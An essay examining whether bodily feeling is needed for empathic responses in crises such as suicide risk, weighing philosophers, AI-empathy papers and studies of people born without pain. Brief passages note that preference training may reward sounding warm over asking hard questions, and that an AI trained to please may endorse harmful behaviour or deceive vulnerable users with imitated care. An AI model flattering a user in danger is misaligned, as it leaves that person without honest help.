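# Is Bodily Empathy Necessary for Responding Well When the Stakes Are High?

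## The claim and its parts

Empathy is the capacity to understand or share what another person feels. One account, familiar in philosophy and psychology and lately in writing about artificial intelligence, holds that empathy depends on the body, because people grasp another's pain by having felt pain themselves. If that is right, and if responding well to someone in danger takes this kind of empathy, then a chatbot that learned mainly from written text lacks something it needs. This matters in practice, since *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) lists mental health support and peer counselling among the settings where people now routinely use such programs.

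The dispute is about high-stakes situations, where a poor response can lead to death, serious injury or lasting harm. An appropriate response does what the situation requires, judged by professional standards or by the outcome.

### One message, five steps

Suppose someone writes, "I've sorted everything out. My sister has the dog now. Thanks for listening all year." The recipient might be a friend, a counsellor on a text line, or a chatbot. Any of them has to notice that something may be wrong, judge how serious it is, be moved to help, and act, and the sender has to accept the help.

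Noticing the risk is harder than it looks, because the message contains no word for pain or sadness and a quick reader could take it for good news. But the National Institute of Mental Health's *Warning Signs of Suicide* (2025) lists saying goodbye, giving away important items and making a will. UMass Memorial Health's *Spotting Suicide Warning Signs* adds sudden calm or happiness after a long depression. The dog also fits, since arranging care for dependents before a suicide very probably involves a trusted person, according to *A Psychometric Pilot Study Examining the Functions of Suicidal Communications*, though the paper reports no known research directly on the point. It also cites a sample of men who had attempted suicide, 38% of whom reported saying goodbye to loved ones first.

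Close relatives can miss these signs. For *Men’s Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, Hofmann and Wagner (2023) interviewed 15 women in Germany who had lost a brother, son, partner or father to suicide in the preceding year. Thirteen had noticed changes, often a better mood or a burst of tidying, but had not read them as warnings. One recalled how pleased the family was when the man cleaned his car and the basement: "I just didn't know those could be signs for suicide." Having feeling bodies and close ties to the men was not enough for these women to recognise the signs. The interviews were only with bereaved women, so we cannot tell from them how often the same behaviour occurs without a suicide following.

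So it is still unclear how serious the situation is. The writer may be planning to die, moving abroad, or going into hospital for a routine operation. The Mayo Clinic's *Stay alert for warning signs of suicide* counts getting affairs in order as a warning sign "when there's no reason to do this". A friend may well know whether there is a reason, and a counsellor may have notes. A chatbot has what the writer typed and, in some products, a stored record of earlier conversations.

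Working out that someone is in danger is not enough to make anyone act. A friend may act out of love, and a counsellor out of care, duty, or both. In a chatbot, something in the training or instructions has to steer the reply towards help, and whether this counts as being "moved" is part of the dispute.

The right way to respond to someone who may be suicidal is fairly well settled. UMass Memorial Health advises asking the person directly about thoughts of suicide, and studies show that asking does not make such thoughts more likely. The next steps are to keep the person away from anything lethal and connect them with help, such as the 988 line in the United States, which takes calls, texts and chats. A friend can also go to the person's home.

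Even then the writer has to answer honestly and take the help, and a medically correct reply can still fail at this last step. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) describes people who asked doctors medical questions online, received abrupt answers, and became too frightened or ashamed to seek further care.

### The argument in three premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

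1. Empathy arises from bodily feeling and sensory contact with others.
2. Good responses in high-stakes situations depend on that empathy.
3. Text-trained systems have neither bodily feeling nor any substitute for it.

It follows that such systems will not respond well, or not reliably, when the stakes are high.

Popular statements of the argument usually give only part of it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love for a reporter, Stephen Asma, a philosopher at Columbia College Chicago, argued in Gizmodo that AI has no body and therefore no source of feelings, and that "Without feelings of pleasure and pain via the body, we don't have any preferences." He discusses consciousness, motivation and decision-making but never mentions empathy, so a reader who wants the full argument has to supply premise 2.

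The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang came closer in *The Atlantic* in June 2026. In a passage reproduced in *bodies. they're gonna need bodies* (botwerks, 2026), he says that emotions require a body and that conscience involves a bodily response, a remnant of having once felt sick with guilt. He allows that a language model can describe what a conscientious character would do, but says "this is not a replacement for a conscience". Chiang thus denies that a substitute exists, a point Asma's essay leaves largely implicit.

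If felt empathy were strictly indispensable to a good response, nothing could replace it, and the phrase "nor any substitute" in premise 3 would be redundant. Anyone who includes the phrase has therefore conceded that empathy matters in a crisis because of what it does. Whether learned knowledge, a trained disposition or a fixed procedure can do the same is then a factual question.

### Four kinds of response under one name

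Researchers use "empathy" for several different things. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks or feels, as when a friend reads the example message and infers that the writer may have decided to die. *Affective empathy* is coming to feel something like what the other person feels, while knowing that the feeling is the other person's. *Empathic concern*, also called compassion, is caring about the writer's welfare and wanting to help, with or without sharing the feeling. *Personal distress* is the friend's own upset, which may lead the friend to help or to put the phone down and hope that somebody else replies.

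Helping out of concern for another can look the same as helping to relieve one's own distress. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which rats learned to free a trapped cage mate, even when that meant forgoing or sharing chocolate. The experimenters interpreted this as empathic helping. Others suspect that each rat was relieving distress it had caught from its companion, and the question remains unsettled.

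Affective empathy could also mislead a friend in this example. If the writer really feels calm because the decision is made, a friend who accurately shares that feeling will feel calm too, and may be reassured. Some of the relatives in Hofmann and Wagner's interviews seem to have responded this way. Here the useful alarm comes more from understanding the situation and caring how it ends than from matching the writer's mood.

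The literature defines affective empathy in ways that differ enough to change the answer. *From Encoding to Generation* defines it as the capacity to produce a response that fits the other person's state. Under that definition, a chatbot that reliably asked the right question would have affective empathy, and a large part of premise 3 would be false regardless of experimental evidence. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the more usual sense, emotionally sharing another's feelings, and reports that language models scored below human participants on tests of it, despite doing well on tests of cognitive empathy. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) distinguishes expressing an emotion, which designers of robots and language models have worked on, from feeling it. The usual sense is more appropriate here because the argument about bodies concerns feeling.

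### Source and channel

Premise 1 combines two roles of the body. The body is the source of a person's own feelings, such as a burn, nausea or a tight chest. It also connects the person to others through voice, face and touch. Someone on the telephone with the writer might hear a flatness that doesn't show in the text.

The source and the channel are easily separated. A counsellor on a text line has the source but almost none of the channel, while a robot with a camera and a microphone has some of the channel and, as far as anyone knows, no source. Schaich Borg and Read draw a related distinction when they ask whether an empathizer comes to know another's state by perceiving, by holding beliefs, or by having feelings of their own. One of their examples is a standard test in which Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is out of the room, and the person tested has to say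 where Sally will look. Passing requires perception and belief but no feeling.

Confusing the two roles leads to bad counterexamples. In *Is Atlantic writer Ted Chiang conscious?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram disputes Chiang's essay and points to patients who cannot move even an eyelid yet turn out to have rich inner lives. Those patients have lost the means of expression, but they still have the bloodstream, hormones and nerves that Chiang's claim is about.

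The channel is also the easier of the two for engineers to supply. Many large language models already process images as well as words, so "text-trained" describes them only loosely. But van Duijn and colleagues report that when models were tested on inferring people's mental states from short films, they did only modestly better with video than with a transcript. They take this as a sign that current models underuse visual information, so the result is little evidence of how much a face or a voice would help a listener who can use it.

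### Three senses of "necessary"

Bodily feeling might be necessary because it is part of what empathy is, because it is needed to acquire the ability, or because it is needed in practice for a good result. A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another.

Van Duijn and colleagues cite a widely used definition by de Vignemont and Singer, on which empathy requires an emotional state that matches the other person's, arises from observing or imagining that person's situation, and comes with awareness of its source. On this definition, there is no empathy without the feeling, but it does not follow that every good response needs the feeling. Schaich Borg and Read argue that a program answering medical questions can do its job without it. They mention a user with bleach in the eye to whom ChatGPT wrote that it was sorry to hear it. People responded favourably, though the program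 had no way to be sorry. Their approval is evidence of how the answer came across, but it does not show that the answer saved the eye.

An example of the second sense would be if people could learn what a burn is like only by getting one. A nurse who scalded her hand as a child could still treat a scald today with that hand numb from a local anaesthetic. She would have needed the pain to learn what a burn is like, but would not need to feel it while treating a patient. A requirement for people may also not apply to machines. Schaich Borg and Read think that mirroring, or using one's own states to represent another's, is likely an important mechanism of some human empathy, but they see no reason why an artificial system must predict feelings in the same way.

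Feeling can be necessary in the third sense without being necessary in the first. Asking someone about suicide doesn't require feeling anything, since anyone can read the question aloud from a card. But the person may answer honestly only to someone who cares. Schaich Borg and Read argue something similar about what they call a care provider, such as a therapist, who must make the patient feel truly cared for. They conclude that an AI in that role would need real feelings, at least by the criteria they adopt. This conclusion depends on their stipulation that the patient must feel cared for and must not be misled, and they accept that future research may find real feelings unnecessary for some people. If the patient's belief that the provider cares is all that heals, a convincing imitation would have the same effect, but it would deceive someone vulnerable.

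The argument works only if "empathy" keeps one meaning throughout. Premise 1 is most plausible when the word means shared feeling, but Premise 2 is most plausible when it means reading the situation accurately and being concerned for the person. Someone who switches from the first meaning to the second has not shown that a good response needs a body.

### How a language model learns

Whether a substitute is possible depends partly on how these systems learn to write. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a typical sequence. Developers first collect an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and train the model to predict each token from those before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters Θ to raise the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ), where uᵢ is the next token and k is the number of earlier tokens used to predict it. Given "My sister has the", the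 model assigns a probability to "dog", to "flu" and to everything else in its vocabulary. This stage yields a program that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers. Finally, they adjust it using feedback. In the best-known method, a second model learns to estimate which answers people prefer, and its scores serve as a reward for the first.

None of these stages requires the model to feel anything, but each could in principle yield a substitute for feeling. Prediction could teach the model what giving away a dog may mean, and feedback could give it a settled tendency to ask about it. Developers can also add a fixed procedure outside the model, such as a filter that shows a crisis number when certain phrases appear. However, Van Duijn and colleagues report that raters tend to find longer replies more empathetic regardless of content. If the people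 who supply training preferences do the same, feedback will reward sounding warm over asking the uncomfortable question.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

| Kind of evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Premise 1, as a claim about what empathy is |
| People who feel little or no pain | Premise 1, as a claim about how people acquire empathy |
| Psychopathy, autism, brain damage, extreme altruism | Premise 2: which kind of empathy goes with helping |
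| Doctors, therapists and crisis counsellors | Premise 2, in practice |
| What language models learn from text | Premise 3: knowledge as a substitute |
| Ratings of comfort from AI and from people | Premises 2 and 3, at the step where help is accepted |
| Chatbots in simulated crises | Premise 3, chiefly at noticing, judging and acting |
| Trials, conversation records and deaths | The conclusion, in real use |
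| Artificial agents with body-like needs | Premises 1 and 3: whether such needs lead an agent to help |

A chatbot that consistently handled crises well would refute the claim that bodily feeling is needed in practice, but it would not affect the claim about what empathy is. One that handled them badly would be much weaker evidence than it seems, since poor training, a missing record of the past year's conversations or a badly written instruction could each cause the same failure. The two sides also disagree about what would count as a body for an artificial agent. Asma considers robots that seek out a charging station when their batteries run low, and thinks this is nothing like hunger, which an animal feels.

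## Philosophical arguments for and against the need for feeling

Philosophers give three main reasons for thinking that a good response to suffering requires feeling. The first is that someone who has never hurt cannot know what hurting is like. The second is that a being with nothing at stake has no reason to care. The third is that people in trouble need somebody to care about them, and with a program there is nobody to do the caring.

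Each of these reasons can support the conclusion that feeling makes a response more admirable, or the different conclusion that it makes the response more likely to help. Suppose the message about the sister and the dog reaches two people. A frightened friend asks, "Are you thinking of killing yourself?" A volunteer on a text line, tired and feeling nothing, types the same question because she was trained to. Both do the right thing, but only the friend does it from feeling. An argument may show that the friend's act is warmer or more admirable and still leave open whether the volunteer's question is any less likely to save the writer. Immanuel Kant similarly distinguished whether an act is right from why it is done, using the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business.

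### Knowing what pain is like

Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), started from the fact that nobody has direct access to another person's sensations. Even if our brother is on the rack, he wrote, we cannot sense his agony while we ourselves are comfortable. We can only imagine ourselves in his place, and our imagination copies "the impressions of our own senses only, not those of his". We then feel a weaker version of his pain, which is stronger the more vividly we imagine it. Smith saw evidence of this in everyday life. People pull back their own leg when they see a blow about to land on somebody else's, and a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope will twist and balance along with him.

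Smith was explaining fellow-feeling between people who have all been hurt at some time. But if imagination can only rework sensations that a person has had, someone who has never felt pain should be unable to form a proper idea of another's pain. The same would apply to a program. The prediction can be tested in people, because a few are born unable to feel pain.

Smith already gives much of the reply. He held that sympathy comes less from seeing a passion than from understanding the situation that causes it. When someone wails and we don't know why, we are more curious than sorry, and we first ask, "What has befallen you?" We blush for a rude man who feels no embarrassment himself. We pity someone who has lost his reason, although he may be laughing and singing. We even sympathise with the dead, because we imagine ourselves lying in the cold and forgotten by our friends. In the last three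 cases, the other person has no such feeling for us to share.

A friend who thought this way about the example message would be alarmed even if the writer felt calm. Smith's cases also show that imagination can be both vivid and wrong. He calls our picture of being dead an illusion. He also says that a mother who hears her sick baby moan adds her own terror about what may follow to her idea of what the baby feels, when the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. That mistake may well lead her to take the baby to a doctor.

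Still, the reply only partly succeeds. Smith's spectator does not need the sufferer's feeling, but he does need feelings of his own, since he works out what the situation means by asking what he would feel in it. A defender of premise 1 can therefore say that a text-trained system lacks the feelings the spectator relies on. The system still has the answer to "What has befallen you?", which comes in words. A well-known thought experiment about an octopus and much research on language models address whether words alone can convey enough.

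Edith Stein, a German philosopher who studied under Edmund Husserl, denied that empathy consists of copying another person's feelings. In *On the Problem of Empathy* (1917), she gives the example of a friend who tells her that he has lost his brother. She becomes aware of the pain as his, without first having to produce a matching pain in herself and assign it to him. If Stein is right, someone who has never had a particular pain can still recognise it in another person.

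Stein's account supports defenders of chatbots less than it might seem to. Svenaeus (2017) reads her as saying that empathy is a feeling-based experience of another person's feeling, and that it develops in three successive steps. She doesn't require the empathiser to copy the other person's feeling, but she still requires a conscious subject who feels, so a program that correctly labelled a message "grief, severe" would not be empathising in her sense.

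Some people who think machines cannot empathise also reject the copying model. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* that an empathising doctor imagines how the illness feels to this patient, with this patient's life, rather than how it would feel to the doctor. They borrow Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that we do not learn that we are sad by noticing that our head is hanging. They conclude that we do not read other people by comparing their outward signs with our own and inferring that the same state lies behind both, but find ourselves moved by them. They add that an AI system could manage only inference by comparison, which would rule out empathy.

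That last step looks doubtful. A language model trained to predict words from other words learns regularities in what people have written about one another. This may well fall short of empathy, but the model doesn't obviously inspect its own inner states and match them to the user's, which is the procedure Wittgenstein's point rules out.

Suppose a program cannot know what a kidney stone feels like. A doctor who has never had one is in a similar position, yet she can know that the pain is severe, what else it might indicate and which drugs relieve it. The right response depends on these facts. Not knowing what the pain is like would lead to a bad response only if knowing it improves a doctor's judgement. It might, particularly when the patient says little and a doctor who remembers similar pain would understand sooner. It could also do harm, if a doctor who bore her own injury easily expects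 everyone else to do the same.

### Having something at stake

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so a person could understand another's danger perfectly and do nothing. We use reason to work out what is true and how to get what we want, but without some passion we wouldn't want anything. Hume also thought that people come to share one another's feelings, since the idea of someone else's distress can become so lively that it turns into distress of our own. In his essay *Against Empathy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz reads Hume as holding that moral judgement depends on this kind of shared feeling. According to the somatic marker hypothesis, a recent view related to Hume's, signals from the body steer our decisions.

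Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) argue in *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* that caring depends on being alive. "An AI cannot die and thus cannot care," they write. A living thing must keep producing its own parts from raw material, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or it dies. That gives it an interest in how things go. An AI's goals come from its designers, who train it to reduce some measure of error, and its hardware has no interest in whether the program continues.

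Bekkers and Ciaunica argue that even a very good imitation of caring is not caring, using an analogy they credit to the philosopher John Searle. A simulated storm does not get the computer wet, and a simulated kidney filters no blood. In *Processed Empathy* (2026), O'Driscoll and Dechant apply the storm analogy to comforting. They argue that a program can process the information that you are sad and predict the right consoling words, but it does not feel the sadness. They acknowledge that their paper draws heavily on Bekkers and Ciaunica, so it is not an independent argument.

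The analogy holds for storms because a storm consists of moving air and water, and the simulation contains neither. It does not hold for arithmetic. If a laptop simulates an old pocket calculator and adds seven to five, it has actually done the addition. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with computers, argues that simulated intelligence may be intelligence but simulated emotion cannot be emotion, a claim Montemayor and colleagues repeat. Whether the analogy applies to comforting depends on whether comforting requires something a simulation lacks, as a storm does, or can be done by a simulation, as addition can.

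It seems to be partly each. A program that recognizes that giving away a dog may be a warning sign has made the right judgement. Advice to rinse bleach out of an eye with water works whoever gives it. The comparison with a simulated storm is fair when it comes to being sorry about the eye. Any relief happens in the person, and the words on the screen are real words that may or may not bring it about.

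The kidney is a weaker example for Bekkers and Ciaunica than the storm, because dialysis machines exist. A dialysis machine is not alive and does not simulate a kidney, but it filters blood well enough to keep people alive, though less well than a healthy kidney. A chatbot's reply also reaches the person who needs it, whereas simulated rain never reaches a field. The comparison shows that a substitute may do the job without being the real thing, but not that a chatbot's reply does.

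Bekkers and Ciaunica could accept most of this. They allow that an AI might be a perfect functional mimic of a feeling being, and such a mimic of a worried friend would ask the right question. Their argument is about whether anybody is there doing the caring, and we can't predict the quality of the reply from it alone. They also raise a practical worry that a very capable system would lack the ethical restraint that shared vulnerability gives to living things, but they offer no tests of this prediction about behaviour.

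Bekkers and Ciaunica's conclusion that no current AI is a subject also depends on an ambitious metaphysics, Biological Idealism, which holds that experience is fundamental and that self-producing life is the necessary physical sign of a mind. Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who think a mental state is a pattern that different materials could carry, and they would reject both the theory and the conclusion. One can reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. Bekkers and Ciaunica cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who ties consciousness to the precariousness of living bodies without, by their account, relying on idealism.

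Having a stake in one's own survival is also different from having a stake in someone else's. A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself but does not care about others. A mother who runs into a burning house for her child risks her own survival because the child's is at stake. If "something at stake" includes the child's survival, the phrase just means caring and cannot explain where caring comes from. If it means only one's own survival, it does not yet give anyone a reason to help others. Bekkers and Ciaunica can reply that mortality is necessary but not sufficient for caring, but the support for that comes mainly from their theory of what a subject is. Researchers have begun giving artificial agents needs of their own, which may show whether such needs lead to helping.

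### Helping without sharing the pain

Another objection to the argument from motivation is that people can help without feeling sympathy. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant imagines a kind man whose own grief has left him with no sympathy for others. He can still help people in need, and he rouses himself to do so because it is his duty. Kant thought the man's action had real moral worth only once he acted from duty without sympathy. But Kant was less hostile to feeling than this suggests. In a later work, he advised people not to avoid sickrooms, because compassion can prompt acts that the thought of duty alone might not.

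Kant's example of the grieving man shows only that a person can do the right thing in a crisis without feeling sympathy. The man understands that he ought to help and decides to, and Kant admires that decision. A program that asks about suicide because its training makes the question likely more closely resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices out of self-interest, though even the shopkeeper has a motive.

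Prinz goes further and argues that morality does not require empathy. *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality* (2013) distinguishes empathy from concern. We can be concerned for a plant, an insect or a fine building in disrepair, though nobody supposes that the building feels anything. Prinz complains that much of the research on "empathic concern" conflates the two, so studies that seem to show the value of empathy may really show the value of concern. He also argues that moral judgement does not follow shared feeling. If a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five, we might feel more for the five but would still judge the killing wrong.

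The psychologist Paul Bloom argues for compassion over empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2014), he uses "empathy" for what Smith called sympathy. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *We Shouldn’t Feel Each Other’s Pain?* (2014), he asks readers to imagine that a close friend's child has drowned. An empathetic response would be to feel the friend's terrible sorrow. A compassionate response would be to feel concern and love for the friend and want to help, without necessarily sharing the anguish. Someone who responded with compassion would clearly be better at telephoning the relatives. Bloom has also said, in a radio interview quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Against Empathy*, that the best therapists and doctors do not feel the suffering of others. A thought experiment cannot establish this factual claim about the two professions.

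Bloom and Prinz also argue that empathy leads people to favour some individuals over others. In an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, people read about Sheri, a patient waiting for treatment, and could move her up the list past others in greater need. Most of those whom the experimenters had encouraged to empathise with her moved her up, while most of the others declined. This should worry anyone who allocates ambulances or hospital beds, since a wrong choice can kill someone they never think about.

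These arguments help the case for a text-trained system less than its defenders might hope. Prinz believes that emotions are essential to moral judgement and motivation, but he prefers emotions such as anger and guilt to empathy. Bloom's compassion includes love. Both men want to replace one feeling with another, so their arguments weaken premise 2 only if "empathy" means shared feeling. A critic of chatbots can drop the requirement of shared pain and say instead that the machine lacks concern. If the critic means felt concern, we still have to ask whether feeling is necessary, because the volunteer seems to manage without feeling much at the time. If the critic means a steady tendency to look after the other person's welfare, it is not obvious that a program must lack it.

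Prinz's critics object that he takes too narrow a view of what empathy is for. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality?* (2019) calls his arguments Kantian and replies that moral competence involves more than making moral judgements. Passos-Ferreira, in *In defense of empathy*, disputes his claim that children can develop morally without it. This dispute concerns the second sense of "necessary", in which feeling is needed to acquire an ability. The volunteer may be able to act without feeling tonight only because, as a child, she was upset when other people were upset. But the claim is about how human children learn, and it leaves open whether a program, which has no childhood, can acquire the same tendency another way.

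Montemayor and colleagues make a different argument, based on motivation rather than sensation. They argue that an AI system has no intention to help anyone, so if it attends to what a patient needs, it does so by luck, and that leaving vulnerable people in its care would therefore be reckless.

The word "accident" seems wrong here. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but it doesn't go off in a fire by accident, because somebody designed it to. The worry is more serious if it is about reliability. The alarm works well in the kinds of fire its makers had in mind but is useless in a flood. A person who wants you to live will keep trying when the script doesn't cover the situation, perhaps by driving over or calling your sister. If a trained disposition is only as good as its designers' foresight, it will fail in unusual cases, and emergencies are often unusual. It may still work in those cases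 if training produces something more general.

### Someone on the other end

The person in trouble may also want the helper's feeling for its own sake, not only for what it leads the helper to do. Smith noticed that people cry harder when they tell their troubles to a sympathetic friend, because telling brings the grief back, but they still feel relieved because the friend's sympathy more than makes up for it. He calls making light of someone's calamity the cruellest insult.

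Montemayor and colleagues apply this argument to medicine and give three practical reasons why care needs human empathy. Patients tend to hint at a problem first, for instance by saying with obvious anxiety that a headache "just kept coming back", and they tell the rest only when they sense that the doctor understands it is important. Patients don't follow about half of all medical recommendations, and they are more likely to follow advice from a doctor they trust. That trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried for them. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when they heard their diagnosis coped better and looked for treatment and support more actively.

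All three benefits work through what the patient perceives. The paper acknowledges this and also concedes that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning inner experiences with a particular feel. It still requires the provider to be an emotional being who attentively follows the patient's shifts of feeling. This moves the argument a long way from premise 1, and it now depends on the claim that a program cannot really attend to anybody.

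Montemayor and colleagues call a convincing imitation "empathy*" and object to it on moral grounds, because any benefit to a person with dementia would depend on deceiving her. They see value in how a competent patient who knows it is a machine might use it, as a kind of clever diary, though they do not expect the same clinical gains and say the question needs research. They also fear that hospitals short of money will buy empathy* and that patients will gradually stop expecting anything else. These are good reasons to be honest about what a chatbot is, but they do not show that people will fare badly with one that is honestly labelled.

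Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, describes an artificial-empathy paradox: people like an AI's empathetic messages until they learn that an AI wrote them. She thinks the label itself causes the change. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote her two explanations. The first is that knowing a machine wrote the words destroys the sense that anyone is sharing the pain. The second is that human empathy is scarce, so receiving it shows that you matter to someone. A friend who sits up with you until four loses a night's sleep and gives you time she could have given someone else. An AI's attention doesn't show that you matter to it, because the AI gives up nothing to provide it and singles nobody out.

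*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that recognition, in a sense taken from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, is more fundamental than empathy. Two people recognise each other when each treats the other as a conscious being with a point of view, and for Hegel this acknowledgement is worth having only if it is mutual. According to the essay, patients may justifiably expect recognition from a clinician, respect for their autonomy presupposes it, and chatbots cannot provide it. The essay argues that there is therefore an "alienating absurdity" in designing chatbots to imitate its outward signs.

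The argument from recognition identifies a real good that better-worded replies would not supply. It is less clear that responding well in an emergency depends on it. Doctors can treat an unconscious patient or Smith's moaning infant well, though neither recognises anybody. If a patient is awake and frightened, the lack of recognition might stop her from talking, or she might hardly notice it until the danger has passed.

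*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) examines how machines' expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them, leaving aside whether machines have empathy. Bloom is a co-author, and the four say they have disagreed in the past about whether empathy is a good thing. They note that human empathy is tiring and biased, so people avoid it with strangers and ration it when they are worn out. In their informal trials, ChatGPT showed neither limitation. They also cite a finding that people often disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worry less about being judged.

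This last finding appears to contradict Montemayor and colleagues, who hold that patients open up only to someone who seems attuned to them. Both could be right, because one set of studies compares attentive doctors with inattentive ones and the other compares a machine with a person. A man ashamed of his drinking might be more willing to tell a machine than his doctor, and more willing to tell an attentive doctor than a brusque one.

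Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that recipients may want to feel that somebody made an effort for them in particular. Perry makes the same point, which Inzlicht and colleagues call an open empirical question. They also think it is dishonest to hide that the words come from a machine. The danger most relevant to a crisis is that an AI that sympathises with everything may support harmful behaviour. A loving friend will sometimes disagree with you, and it is uncertain whether a system trained to please can do the same.

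Tagesson and Stenseke answer Perry more directly. They accept that sharing an experience may be beyond AI, but deny that the value of empathy depends on the recipient's attitude. A child may doubt that her mother understands her, but this does not make the mother's empathy less valuable. They add that attitudes change, citing an experiment in which people who were told beforehand that an AI had caring motives found it more empathetic than did people who were told that it was manipulative or had no motives. They also imagine a personalised system that treats one user as more important than anyone else, and expect that user to find its care authentic.

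The mother's empathy has value partly because it is real and partly because she acts on it, feeding and protecting the child whether or not the child believes in her, so her example does not show that imitated empathy would have the same value. The experiment on motives shows that a description can change what people perceive. That is useful to designers, but it is also what Montemayor and colleagues fear, since the researchers changed people's belief in the AI's care without giving the AI any. The personalised system might seem more sincere, but it would lose the impartiality that Inzlicht and colleagues admire. Perry's point about the effort of empathy fits friendship better than rescue, because callers know that a crisis counsellor is a stranger who will talk to whoever comes next.

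The right act is harder to separate from the feeling behind it here than it was earlier. The treatment for a burn or an overdose is separate from the motive for giving it, but some things that people want from each other include the motive. An apology from someone who isn't sorry is defective, however well it is worded. Being cared about also depends on the motive, so anyone who needs to be cared about cannot get that from something that does not care. The defender of premise 2 still has to show that people in mortal danger need to be cared about to survive the night, not just that they have good reasons to want it.

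### What only evidence can decide

If people who have never felt pain turn out to judge it accurately in others, then imagination does not have to copy a sensation we have had ourselves, and Smith's account of how we understand each other's pain will need correcting. The result would not automatically apply to a computer program, because these people have still felt fear, loneliness and breathlessness.

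Research on motivation has to separate concern from shared feeling, as Prinz demands, and test which is associated with helping when it requires sacrifice. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) reports that sharing another person's pain often leads to helping, but that this varies with how close the two people are and whether they belong to the same group. For a program, the useful question is whether a trained disposition to protect people lasts through a long conversation with a user who argues back, in a case nobody foresaw.

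Testing the argument about relationship requires evidence on whether people who know they are talking to a machine tell it the truth and then take the step that keeps them alive. The answer may depend on what help they would otherwise have had. Perry could be right that a machine is much worse than an attentive friend, but someone awake at four in the morning with no friend to call might still be better off with the machine than with nothing.

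## Experiments on people who feel no pain or less pain

Smith held that we picture another person's pain by reworking sensations of our own. Neuroscientists have a modern version of this idea, called the shared representations account. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the view that we share someone's pain by using some of the brain functions involved in feeling our own.

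Most of the support comes from brain scans. The anterior insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain, and the anterior midcingulate cortex, near the midline, become more active when people receive a painful shock and when they watch someone else receive one. Researchers link these regions to the unpleasantness of pain. They link the somatosensory cortex to the location and strength of pain, but disagree about whether it also contributes to empathy.

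This overlap doesn't show that watching pain and feeling it are the same process, since one brain region can have several functions. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* (Riečanský and Lamm, 2019) mentions findings that the "pain" regions may respond to anything intense or striking. A better test is to change how much pain observers feel, or to study observers who feel none. On a strict reading of the account, people who have never felt pain should be bad at recognising it in others, and a drug that dulls someone's own pain should also dull their response to a stranger's.

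### People born without pain

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare and dangerous inherited condition in which a person has never felt normal physical pain. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* (Gerrans, 2024) quotes a case report on a woman with numerous burns and cuts, who often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed she was hurt.

Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist at the Pitié-Salpêtrière Hospital in Paris, and his colleagues compared how patients with this condition and people who feel pain normally judged other people's pain. They published the results as *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006).

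When the researchers described imaginary painful situations in words, the patients' pain ratings did not differ from those of the comparison group. The patients knew how much things hurt, presumably because other people had told them throughout their lives. They were also about as likely as the comparison group to infer pain from facial expressions.

The difference appeared when the patients watched video clips of painful events with no face, cry or flinch to show how the victim felt. They rated the pain significantly lower, and their ratings varied more from one patient to another. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

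Patients' pain ratings, both for faces and for filmed injuries, were strongly correlated with their emotional empathy scores. The comparison group showed no such correlation. One explanation is that most people can draw on their own memory of pain, so their judgement depends little on how empathetic they are, whereas the patients have to infer how much something hurts, and only the more empathetic ones do this fully. Danziger and colleagues conclude that people who have never had normal pain can still perceive and empathise with it in others, but may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing.

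This counts against the strict form of premise 1, though the patients' one failure is relevant to emergencies. Someone with a serious injury may be silent, unconscious or determined not to make a fuss, and a helper who relies on faces and cries could misjudge how bad the injury is. The failure occurs at the step of judging severity, and it is only a tendency, since the more empathetic patients largely avoided it.

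### What their brains do

In 2009 Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 people without the condition. The participants saw, among other things, a finger caught in a pair of shears and a man's face screwed up in pain, according to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*. Danziger said the team had expected a huge difference between the groups, but the anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex responded in both. In *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, Jarrett (2009) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this result challenges the idea of an automatic "mirror matching mechanism" in which these regions replay the observer's own pain.

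The groups did differ in other ways. Stronger activity in the two regions went with stronger physical arousal in people who feel pain, but not in the patients. Patients with higher empathy scores had more activity in midline brain regions that help people take another's perspective. According to the review *Walking a fine line*, the questionnaire measured affective empathy, so these patients reported sharing other people's emotions, not merely understanding them. Danziger told Science News that for such patients empathy is "far from automatic". He also said that interference from nearby bone kept the team from measuring the amygdala, a region important for emotion that might still contain a mirror system for pain.

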